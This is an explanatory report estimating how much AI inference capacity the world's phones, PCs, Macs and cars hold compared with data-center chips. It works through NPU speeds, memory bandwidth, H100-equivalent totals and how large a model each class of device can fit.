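# Phones, laptops and cars as capacity for running AI outside data centers

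## What does it mean to run an AI model on a phone, a laptop or a car?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. The best models run almost entirely in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized AI chips. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own most of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

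Billions of phones, laptops and cars contain processors that can run AI models. Jarich, in *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, rounded the number of smartphones in use to 5 billion. He calculated that if all of them had top-end chips, they would have ten times the computing capacity of a future world with about 5 million data-center chips, though he concedes that few phones have such chips. Roughly 20 million AI chips had already shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The *AI beyond data centres report* (2025), from the consultancy Access Partnership, recommends spreading inference across billions of devices because the consultancy expects data centers to fall far short of demand by 2030.

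An instance is one running copy of a model working on one stream of tasks. A phone that suggests the next word of a text message is running an instance, but of a model far less capable than one that can do a day's programming. Whether phones, laptops and cars add many capable instances to those in data centers depends on what happens inside a device when a model runs.

### One request, from prompt to answer

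Suppose someone asks a phone to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. The model on the phone is a large file of weights, the numbers set during training. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, Dong and Jiang (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on commercial smartphones. The figures in this example come from their measurements. Qwen3-4B is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and run it. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights on servers they control, so a phone's owner could not install those models even if they fit.

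A phone must load a model's weights into memory before it can run the model. A model with 4 billion weights takes 8 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight, a common format for finished models. That is half the memory of the 16 GB flagship phones tested in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality somewhat. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 2 GB. Developers can also round the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, which is riskier. In matched tests on two small Llama models, Cai and colleagues found that rounding these values more than doubled speed but made the models 5 to 21 percent worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

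Next, software on the phone cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is far longer than the owner's one sentence because it also holds instructions, a written description of everything on the screen and a record of the steps so far. Dong and Jiang reconstructed the prompts of two existing phone agents and found that the prompt for a single action averaged 11,400 tokens in one and 5,700 in the other.

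Inference then goes through two stages. In prefill, the processor works through all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It saves the results for each token in the key-value cache, a working memory that grows with the length of the text, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every new token. On the phone's AI processor, prefill ran at 1,473 tokens per second. The second stage, decode, writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Decode ran at 17.9 tokens per second, about 82 times slower than prefill.

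That drop has little to do with arithmetic, because decode speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which a processor can read directly from main memory. Reading 2 GB of weights 17.9 times a second requires about 36 GB per second (own calculation), close to the maximum of 39.7 GB per second that Cai and colleagues measured for a similar processor in a 2024 flagship.

The model outputs a short command, such as a tap on the calendar entry. The phone carries it out, the screen changes, and the cycle starts again with a new prompt. At the measured speeds, reading 11,400 tokens takes 7.7 seconds, and writing 100 tokens of reasoning before the command takes another 5.6, or about 13 seconds per tap (own arithmetic). This estimate is too low, because the reading (prefill) speed was measured on a prompt of only 128 tokens and longer contexts slow the processor down. Dong and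 Jiang cut the time per step by up to 85 percent by having the model choose from a short list of labelled actions as soon as prefill ends, mostly without written reasoning.

Data centers get around the bandwidth problem by batching, which a phone with one user cannot do. The operator serves many requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights that fill 500 GB at 4 bits each. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users share it. Kimi K2.6 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which saves time by using only part of its weights for each token but still needs all 500 GB to be available.

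Laptops and cars go through the same steps. Laptops tend to have more memory than phones, and some have a separate graphics card with its own fast memory. A car's driving computer processes camera images while it is running, and the manufacturer decides what else may run on it.

### What an NPU is, and what TOPS measures

A phone's main chip combines three kinds of processor that share one memory. The CPU, or central processing unit, has a few flexible cores that can follow almost any instructions, and it runs the operating system and apps. The GPU, or graphics processing unit, has many simpler cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits AI. The NPU, or neural processing unit, is even more specialized. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an NPU has low-power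 circuits for that job. According to IBM's *NPU vs. GPU*, NPU designers also prioritize how data moves through the chip.

This specialization makes an NPU less flexible. It supports only certain operations, usually through its manufacturer's own software. Android Authority complained in January 2026 that phone makers had never opened their NPUs to app developers as a real platform, which left users with a small set of features, mostly Google's.

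Manufacturers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The figure is the peak rate for numbers of a given size, with every arithmetic unit busy. Cai and colleagues put recent phone CPUs at about 0.5 TOPS, GPUs at about 4 and NPUs at more than 15. When they tested the NPU in a Xiaomi 15, a 2024 flagship phone, it reached 16.15 TOPS on 8-bit numbers. Futuresource's *AI is trading the cloud for your pocket* reports much higher advertised figures, from 35 to 85 TOPS for flagship phone chips in 2025. The gap does not prove exaggeration, because those are partly different chips and some vendors may be quoting rates for smaller number formats. Still, multiplying an advertised figure by a number of phones could overstate their usable capacity.

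Even an accurate TOPS figure describes prefill much better than decode. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, explains why with the roofline model. In this model, a processor's real speed is the lower of two limits: its peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads. The Xiaomi's NPU, at 16.15 TOPS and 39.7 GB per second, would need to perform about 400 operations per byte to reach its rated speed. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights, and decode needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or four operations per byte. The NPU would therefore run at about 1 percent of its rated speed (own arithmetic), and doubling its TOPS would not speed up decode.

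Software matters nearly as much as the chip. Running one small model on one phone, Cai and colleagues got 1,464 tokens per second in prefill with Qualcomm's software for its own NPU, and 115 with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program that left the NPU's matrix circuits idle. In decode, the CPU was usually the fastest of the three processors. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) found the reverse, with the CPU faster in prefill and the NPU faster in decode. Idle matrix circuits could explain why the NPU was slower in prefill. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) found that the faster processor in decode varied from model to model.

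NPUs do not always use less energy than CPUs and GPUs. Microsoft's *All about neural processing units (NPUs)* describes them as far more efficient at AI tasks, which fits prefill. But in decode with Qualcomm's software, Cai and colleagues measured roughly two to four times as much energy per token on the NPU as on the CPU or GPU.

### Measuring devices against data-center chips

The usual unit for comparing the computing power of phones and data centers is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 data-center chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

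"Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for cases where half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Jarich used this higher kind of figure for the H200, 4,000 TOPS. The dense figure for the H100 is about 1,980 TOPS.

By that measure, it takes about 120 phones like the Xiaomi 15 to equal one H100. It takes fewer than 60 to match its memory bandwidth, since SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 at 3,350 GB per second and the phone's CPU and GPU reach 57 to 60. It takes five to match its memory, at 16 GB each against the H100's 80 (own arithmetic in all three cases). Phones therefore look better by the measures that matter most for decode. But the memory is split across five phones, and no single phone can hold a model that needs 80 GB.

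In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that covers memory and the links between chips as well as computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that by this index the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain useful for adding up hardware, but they are a poor measure of how many instances the hardware can run.

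### What counts as a capable instance

A capable instance is one that can carry out multi-step work on its own at a useful speed. In its model of data-center capacity, Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, which is one standard for a useful speed. Human thought is a slower standard. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a person thinks through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 per second (own arithmetic). The phone in the example runs at 18 tokens per second, which is between the two.

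Models often need many more tokens than people do, however. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, according to the same Epoch article. At 17.9 tokens per second, a phone would take about 1.6 to 15.5 hours to write that many (own arithmetic), and a model small enough to run on it might not be able to do the task.

"Capable" also needs a standard of quality, and two are reasonable. Under a fixed standard, an instance is capable if it can do what the best models of late 2026 can do. Under a moving standard, it has to match the best models of the day. Suppose that a good phone in 2030 can run a model as able as the best of late 2026, while the models in data centers have moved far ahead. Every such phone could host a capable instance under the fixed standard, but none could under the moving one. The fixed standard suits questions about what a copy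 could do, for good or harm, because a task that is dangerous or valuable today remains so when better models appear. The moving standard is better for questions of competition, such as who does most of the world's AI research.

The choice can change a count greatly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. The count also depends on when it is made, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That trend favors phones under the fixed bar, but less than the 13-fold figure suggests. Some of the savings come from better data-center chips and from batching, and a model can become cheaper to serve without becoming small enough for a phone.

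The number of copies of a model that can run at once matters because some arguments about the future of AI rest on computing power being scarce. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats this number as a key parameter, since it affects how much a new model can change on the day it is ready. That paper and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* both point out that the same chips can run fewer copies if each copy needs more computing power to do its best work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Estimates like this start from data-center chips, and Epoch AI's totals for Nvidia leave out gaming GPUs and the chips in self-driving cars. Computing power may therefore be less scarce than those arguments assume. If hardware outside data centers can host capable instances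 in large numbers, more copies can run than the estimates imply, some of them on devices that belong to billions of separate owners.

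## How much computing power do the world's phones, computers and cars hold?

Smartphones make up most of the hardware outside data centers. Jarich, who heads the research arm of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that about 4.5 billion were in use in mid-2025. There are around a hundred million each of PCs with NPUs, PCs with gaming cards and recent Macs, and about 5 million Teslas.

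Estimating computing power from these counts requires the typical peak TOPS, memory and memory bandwidth for each class of device. Companies advertise these figures for their newest products but publish much less about the average device in use, so several inputs below are assumptions and the totals are rough. Any total without a named source is this report's own calculation.

### Smartphones

Jarich multiplied 5 billion phones by 40 TOPS, the speed makers claim for top-end phone chips, to get 200 billion TOPS. For data centers, he imagined a future with 5 million Nvidia H200 chips at 4,000 TOPS each, or 20 billion TOPS, which gives his ratio of ten to one. His arithmetic is correct, but most of the inputs need changing.

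Using the H200's dense speed of about 1,980 TOPS instead of 4,000 doubles the phones' lead to twenty to one, or 101 million H100-equivalents against 5 million.

But Jarich's hypothetical fleet is far smaller than the real one. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Compared with that total, the phones' lead in computing power falls to five to one.

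The 40 TOPS per phone is the weakest input, because few phones have chips that fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so a chip that reaches 40 TOPS with 4-bit numbers would reach about 20 with the 8-bit numbers that define an H100-equivalent. If all 4.5 billion phones were as fast as the Xiaomi 15, which reached 16 TOPS in tests by Cai and colleagues, they would equal 36 million H100s, about a third of what Jarich's inputs imply.

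Most phones are slower, though it is hard to say how many. *AI beyond data centers* (Access Partnership, 2025) quotes Samsung's device chief, who expected to have AI features on more than 400 million Galaxy devices by the end of 2025. That would be about 9 percent of the world's smartphones, although some of those devices are tablets and some of the features run in the cloud. More than a billion iPhones are in use, and those from the past several years also have fairly fast NPUs. A middle estimate of 1.5 billion fast phones, a third of the total, seems reasonable.

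The table below gives three cases. Cai and colleagues measured the fast phone's 16 TOPS and 58 GB per second on the Xiaomi (the bandwidth is that of its CPU and GPU). The other phones have only a CPU at 0.5 TOPS in the low case and a GPU at 4 TOPS in the high case. Both figures are from the same researchers and describe recent phones. The remaining inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
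|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fast phones | 450 million | 1.5 billion | 2.25 billion |
| Each fast phone | 16 TOPS, 8 GB, 58 GB/s | 16 TOPS, 8 GB, 58 GB/s | 40 TOPS, 12 GB, 58 GB/s |
| Each other phone | 0.5 TOPS, 3 GB, 10 GB/s | 2 TOPS, 4 GB, 17 GB/s | 4 TOPS, 6 GB, 34 GB/s |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 5 million | 15 million | 50 million |
| Total memory, in terabytes (TB) | 16 million | 24 million | 41 million |
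| Total bandwidth, in TB per second | 67 million | 138 million | 207 million |

The corrected range for phones is therefore 5 to 50 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 101 million that Jarich's inputs imply. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how many phones are fast and whether the advertised TOPS are accurate. Memory varies much less between the cases, because even cheap phones need a few gigabytes to run their apps.

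The world's phones will not catch up with flagship models quickly. Jarich described a phone market growing by 1 percent a year, and shipments have since fallen, so owners will keep many of today's slower phones for years.

### PCs and Macs

Intel calculated its total more carefully than GSMA in one respect, by starting from chips it had actually shipped. At a briefing in early 2026, Intel fellow Tom Petersen put the company's installed base at four "ZOPS", according to PC Gamer's *Intel says it has shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors*. One ZOP is a billion TOPS, so the total is 4 billion TOPS, or about 40 TOPS per processor. That is about 2 million H100-equivalents, at 1,980 TOPS per H100.

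In theory, that is more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference combined, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

However, an average of 40 TOPS looks too high for the NPUs alone. Intel's first AI PC chip, Meteor Lake, has an NPU rated at about 11 TOPS, and only later chips such as Lunar Lake have much faster ones. Intel probably added up the CPU, GPU and NPU in each processor. The sum is a fair measure of peak arithmetic, but a program rarely keeps all three busy, and they share one connection to memory. If we counted only an 11-TOPS NPU in every processor, the total would be 0.6 million H100-equivalents, so the plausible range for Intel is about 0.6 to 2 million.

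Intel counts processors shipped. Some may be unsold or broken, but this has little effect on the total because nearly all are less than three years old. Leaving out PCs with NPUs from AMD and Qualcomm has a larger effect, and adding them might bring the number to 130 million (assumed). More than a billion PCs are in use, so probably around a tenth of them have an NPU. The share is much higher among new PCs, since people keep their old ones for years. Deloitte cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI PCs would make up 31 percent of PC sales by the end of 2025.

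Together, 130 million such PCs have about 2 million TB of memory and 12 million TB per second of bandwidth, assuming 16 GB and 90 GB per second each. At Intel's average of 40 TOPS per PC, their combined computing power equals that of 2.6 million H100s.

Gaming PCs are fewer but much faster. Their separate graphics cards have their own memory and arithmetic circuits like those in Nvidia's data-center chips. *How are compute assets distributed in the world?*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates the cards' combined speed at 1.2 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second, assuming 12 million cards a year for five years at 20 trillion operations per second each. That equals the 16-bit speed of about 1.2 million H100s.

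The post's total is almost certainly too low for today. It leaves out laptops, and its typical card, the RTX 2080, dates from 2018. The 20 trillion operations also exclude the card's tensor cores, the circuits Nvidia added for AI. Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs had its RTX cards. A newer mid-range card, the RTX 4060, has 8 GB of memory, 272 GB per second of bandwidth and an advertised 242 TOPS, or about 120 for dense calculations.

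If 100 million PCs had a card like this one, the cards would have as much computing power as 6 million H100s, over twice as much as all the PCs with NPUs. They would also have 27 million TB per second of memory bandwidth, a fifth as much as all the world's phones in the middle case. Their weak point is memory, because each card holds only 8 GB, for a total of 0.8 million TB. A card can also use its PC's main memory, but only slowly.

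Macs, by contrast, have a lot of memory relative to their computing power. Since late 2020, Apple has been building them with its own chips, in which the CPU, GPU and NPU share one pool of fairly fast memory. Apple sells more than 20 million Macs a year, so about 100 million with these chips are probably in use. Apple rates the NPU at 11 TOPS in the first of these chips, the M1, and at 38 TOPS in the 2024 M4. If the Macs in use average 15 TOPS, 12 GB of memory and 100 GB per second of bandwidth, together they have only 0.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, but 1.2 million TB of memory and 10 million TB per second of bandwidth. A small number of expensive Macs have 128 GB or more, and these matter disproportionately for large models.

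This tally leaves out about a billion older PCs with neither an NPU nor a separate graphics card. At 8 GB each, they hold perhaps 8 million TB of memory, but they have little computing speed.

### Cars

Cars have the most powerful AI computers of any consumer product, but there are too few of them to add much to the total. About 5 million Teslas were on the road at the end of 2024, according to Jarich. Tesla advertised 144 TOPS for the driving computer it introduced in 2019. Assuming each car has one, with 16 GB of memory and 136 GB per second of bandwidth, the fleet has the computing power of 400,000 H100s and holds 80,000 TB of memory. Elon Musk has proposed using parked Teslas for inference, but he assumes a fleet of 100 million, 20 times as many.

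Other makers' cars would not raise the total much. Deloitte writes that most self-driving vehicles use GPUs only slightly less powerful than those in data centers, but few such vehicles exist. A million self-driving vehicles at 1,000 TOPS each would add 0.5 million H100-equivalents. Ordinary driver-assistance systems are far more common but far weaker. The EyeQ4, a widely used chip from the supplier Mobileye, is rated at 2.5 TOPS, so a hundred million cars with one would add 0.13 million H100-equivalents.

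### What data centers hold

Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The stock has since doubled. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2025. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported, the total would reach about 42 million by the third quarter of 2026.

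Quarterly sales lead to the same total. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, the five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, two thirds of them from Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the first three quarters of 2026 added roughly 5.7, 7.1 and 8.9 million, which also brings the total to 42 million, and it would reach about 53 million by the end of the year. This agreement is weak confirmation, because all of these figures probably rest on Epoch's sales estimates. Epoch's confidence intervals for individual chips typically span a factor of two, and its totals omit smaller chip makers and do not subtract retired chips.

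Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second (range 68 to 75 million), growing 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth on each chip's data sheet. The estimate is consistent with a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, since 20 million H100s at 3.35 TB per second each would have a total of 67 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the total would have reached about 150 million TB per second if bandwidth grew only as fast as computing power after the end of 2025, or about 200 million if it kept growing 4.1-fold a year.

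Epoch AI's model of the world's inference capacity includes 27,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with 13.4 TB of memory each, and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, with 20.7 TB each. Together they hold 0.8 million TB and make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the other chips have the same ratio of memory to computing power, all AI chips held about 2 million TB at the end of 2025. At the growth rates used for bandwidth, the total would reach 4 to 6 million TB by the third quarter of 2026.

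### The comparison

The table uses the middle case for phones and counts only each device's main AI hardware. Figures for phones, PCs and cars are for 2025 or slightly earlier.

| | Number in use | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Memory (million TB) | Bandwidth (million TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.5 billion | 15 | 24 | 138 |
| PCs with NPUs | 130 million | 2.6 | 2.1 | 12 |
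| Gaming cards | 100 million | 6.1 | 0.8 | 27 |
| Macs with Apple chips | 100 million | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Teslas | 5 million | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **All of these devices** | 4.8 billion | **25** | **28** | **188** |
| **AI chips sold by end of 2025** | | **20** | **2** | **70** |
| **AI chips sold by third quarter of 2026** | | **42** | **4–6** | **150–200** |

At the end of 2025, phones were clearly ahead of data centers in memory, by about twelve to one, and in bandwidth, by about two to one. They were slightly behind in computing power, though the range for phones is wide enough that they may have been ahead. By the third quarter of 2026, data centers had almost three times the phones' computing power and at least as much bandwidth. Only the phones' lead in memory is secure, since even the low estimate for phones, 16 million TB, is well over twice the highest estimate for data centers.

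The device figures are older than the latest data-center figures. Newer ones would be somewhat higher, but owners replace only part of the world's phones and PCs each year, while the stock of data-center chips more than doubles.

The bandwidth comparison is biased against the devices, because the phones' figure is based on how fast a program could read from memory, while the data-center figure comes from data sheets. Epoch AI fitted its inference model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, and found that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated computing speed but only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, partly because chips in a rack spend time passing data to each other. Devices may well still be ahead in achieved bandwidth.

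Even a capable NPU sits idle until someone installs a program that needs it. Intel does not collect data on how people use its chips, and Petersen called their usefulness the critical question. He compared them with the floating-point units in early PCs, which he said went unused for decades until software made them indispensable. Deloitte predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would happen in data centers or on companies' own AI servers, because NPUs are only powerful enough for one-shot tasks such as summarizing an email. That reason understates what NPUs can do, since Dong and Jiang ran a multi-step agent on a phone's NPU.

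### Could devices make up for a shortage of data centers?

Access Partnership makes the boldest case for devices. It forecasts that by 2030 the world will need 32.8 quettaFLOPs (1 quettaFLOP is 10³⁰ FLOPs) of inference and that data centers will supply 14.1, leaving a gap of 18.7. The consultancy estimates that filling the gap with data centers would take about 1,000 more very large ones, $2.8 trillion of investment and 596 terawatt-hours of electricity. It expects 98 percent of demand in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa to go unmet.

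In one place, the consultancy defines a FLOP as one operation per second, but its chart shows annual demand and supply. Only the annual reading makes sense, because a gap of 18.7 quettaFLOPs per second would take 9 quadrillion H100s to fill. Spread over a year, the gap equals the output of about 300 million H100s running continuously at full 8-bit speed.

The devices in the table equal 25 million. If they all ran at peak all year, they would fill about 8 percent of the gap. Jarich's uncorrected total of 101 million would fill only a third of it. To fill the whole gap by 2030, as the consultancy hopes, devices would need twelve times their present computing power, and their owners could never use them for anything else.

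A shortage in 2030 is quite possible, but any estimate of its size is close to a guess. Supply could exceed Access Partnership's forecast, which is based on data-center operators' public commitments. Access Partnership calculates that 12 quettaFLOPs of demand would remain unmet even if operators turned all their training capacity over to inference. That implies a total supply of about 20.8 quettaFLOPs, or roughly 330 million H100s, which the world's stock would pass around the end of 2028 if it kept growing at the latest rate. Demand could also exceed the forecast. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens AI providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the 3.4-fold growth it estimates for the capacity to produce them.

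Access Partnership also claims that running AI on devices cuts power use by about 90 percent. It says the models on devices are typically lightweight, so some of the saving may come from using a smaller model, which a data center could also run.

The report lists no sponsor in its opening pages or executive summary. Access Partnership is a commercial consultancy that helps companies enter markets and deal with governments. Makers of phones and phone chips would gain if policymakers followed the report's advice. That is a reason to check its numbers, but the arithmetic above is a stronger reason to doubt them.

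### Why the totals do not count instances

Total bandwidth measures how much data the devices could read in a second, but batching lets data centers get far more tokens from each reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could write up to 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, the model with a trillion weights, for prompts of 8,000 tokens. These chips have a rated bandwidth of 28 million TB per second. The 1.5 billion fast phones in the middle case have 87 million, about three times as much. If each phone wrote the 17.9 tokens per second that Dong and Jiang measured, the phones could write 27 billion tokens per second in total, only a third more than the data-center chips. They would also be using a model with 4 billion weights, 250 times smaller than Kimi K2.6.

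Longer prompts narrow the data centers' advantage. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which Epoch uses to represent demanding work by AI agents, the same chips produce only 500 million tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second for each user, that is enough for 14 million simultaneous users, compared with 570 million for the shorter prompts. Phones also slow down with long prompts, and many could not store the key-value cache for 128,000 tokens.

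Devices have their clearest lead in memory, but memory is also where adding them up misleads most. In the middle case, the world's phones hold 24 million TB, equal to 48 million copies of Kimi K2.6 at 500 GB each. However, no phone could hold a copy on its own, because none has anywhere near 500 GB of memory.

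## How large a model fits in a device's memory?

To run at full speed, a model needs room in a device's memory for its weights, its key-value cache and the software that runs it:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + key-value cache + overhead

"Parameters" here means the number of weights, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 GB for its weights, one with 32 billion needs 16 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB.

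Real files are usually larger than the formula gives, because most 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for every small group of weights, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters. Its weights should take 408 GB at 4 bits, but the 4-bit version occupies about 493 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. At the same rate, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 19 GB and a trillion-parameter model about 600 GB (own arithmetic).

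### The cache for a long task

The model's design determines how fast the key-value cache grows. Each attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, has several parallel units called key-value heads. For each token, every head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The cache per token, in bytes, is therefore 2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per list × bytes per number.

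Qwen3-4B, the phone model in the dentist example, has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so at 2 bytes per number the cache takes 147,456 bytes per token. The 11,400-token prompt in Dong and Jiang's reconstruction would need 1.7 GB of cache, almost as much memory as the weights. A task that fills 128,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI uses for demanding agent work, would need 19 GB, more than nine times as much as the weights.

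Newer small models can have the same problem. APXML's online memory calculator lists an identical cache per token for *Spark X2.5 4B*, a model from August 2026. For 8,000 tokens at 4 bits, it estimates a total of 5.5 GB: 1.9 GB of weights, 1.1 GB of cache and 2.5 GB of overhead. Lean phone software probably needs less overhead, so the estimates below assume 0.5 GB.

Larger models do not always need a larger cache. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* compares three models with about 30 billion parameters each. Meta's Muse Glimmer needs 52 kilobytes of cache per token, Qwen3.6 27B needs 64, and Google's Gemma 4 31B needs 840. For 128,000 tokens, that works out to about 7, 8 and 110 GB.

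The 110 GB figure, which would rule out almost every consumer device, overstates the memory needed. Most layers in Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer use sliding-window attention, which looks back over only a limited stretch of recent text, so software can discard the older entries. In Gemma 4, five of every six layers use it, and these layers have 16 key-value heads each, while the rest have 4. If all heads are the same size, only 40 of the 840 kilobytes per token keep accumulating as the text grows. Gemma 4 would then need about 5 GB for 128,000 tokens, plus a smaller amount for the recent text, and Muse Glimmer would need about 2 GB.

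The table adds the parts together, and the totals are this report's own calculations. The cache size for the largest model comes from the published design of Kimi K2, which heavily compresses its keys and values.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Total for a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 19 GB | 21–22 GB |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 2–8 GB | 19–25 GB |
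| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 9 GB | at least 510 GB |

On a long task, a small model with an inefficient cache can need as much memory as a model eight times its size. Developers can halve the cache by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, or shrink it by having the agent drop old screens from its prompt. For a single tap with an 11,400-token prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model needs only about 4 GB in total.

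### How much memory devices can spare

The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of memory, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). Phones that cost $600 or more averaged about 11 GB. Phones already in use have less, because many are several years old or were cheap when new. The middle case in the previous section is about 5 GB per phone.

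A model can use only part of a phone's memory, because the operating system and open apps can easily take half. If the model uses too much, the system starts closing other apps or the model itself. Assuming that half is free, a phone with 8 GB can barely hold the 4-billion-parameter model and its 11,400-token prompt. With the same model, a 12 GB phone has room for about 24,000 tokens and a 16 GB phone for about 37,000. Even the rare phones with 24 GB would run out at around 64,000 tokens, half the length of the long task. They would also have too little free memory for the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model.

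Computers can spare a larger share of their memory. APXML counts 18 of 24 GB as usable on a Mac with an M4 chip, and 11.2 of 12 GB on a graphics card, because the operating system mostly uses the PC's main memory. A 32-billion-parameter model on a long task therefore needs a card with 24 GB or a computer with about 32 GB. This is consistent with Notebookcheck's advice that Muse Glimmer needs an RTX 4090, an RTX 5090 or a Mac with an M4 Max chip.

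Few gaming cards have that much memory, though the best survey, which the game store Steam conducts among its users, is hard to interpret. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that 25.9 percent of those users had 16 GB of video memory in July 2026. TechRadar (2026) adds that 36 percent had 16 GB or more and 47 percent had 8 GB or less. In August 2025, the share with 16 GB was 6.8 percent.

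New cards probably do not explain all of that jump. HotHardware suspects that the figure includes many integrated graphics chips, which use the PC's main memory. The share of users with 64 GB of video memory also rose in July, which supports this suspicion because consumer cards do not come that large. Verdict cites Meta as saying that none has even 55 GB. Steam's owner, Valve, also corrected errors in how the survey counted video memory in early 2026, according to Notebookcheck.

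Probably about 3 percent of gaming cards have 24 GB or more, although the survey, taken at face value, would put about 10 percent of users above 16 GB. The 8 GB per card assumed in the previous section may be somewhat low, but correcting it would barely change the world total.

Macs have from 8 GB of memory in older laptops to 512 GB in the most expensive Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) lists the memory options for the current Mac Studio, which start at 32 GB. Tesla's 2019 driving computer splits its 16 GB between two chips, so an AI model running on one chip can use at most 8 GB, and only while the car is parked.

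The next table gives the estimated share of each device class that could hold each model at 4 bits. These shares are assumptions informed by the figures above, not survey results.

| | 4 billion parameters, one short step | 32 billion, long task | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 33% | almost none | none |
| PCs with NPUs | almost all | 25% | none |
| Gaming cards | 90% | 3% | none |
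| Macs with Apple chips | almost all | 10% | none |
| Teslas, parked | almost all | none | none |

Based on the installed bases in the previous section, I estimate that about 1.8 billion devices could hold the small model, and 1.5 billion of them are phones. About 45 million devices, or 1 percent of the total, could hold the 32-billion-parameter model. The 45 million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because it depends on how many PCs with NPUs have 32 GB of memory.

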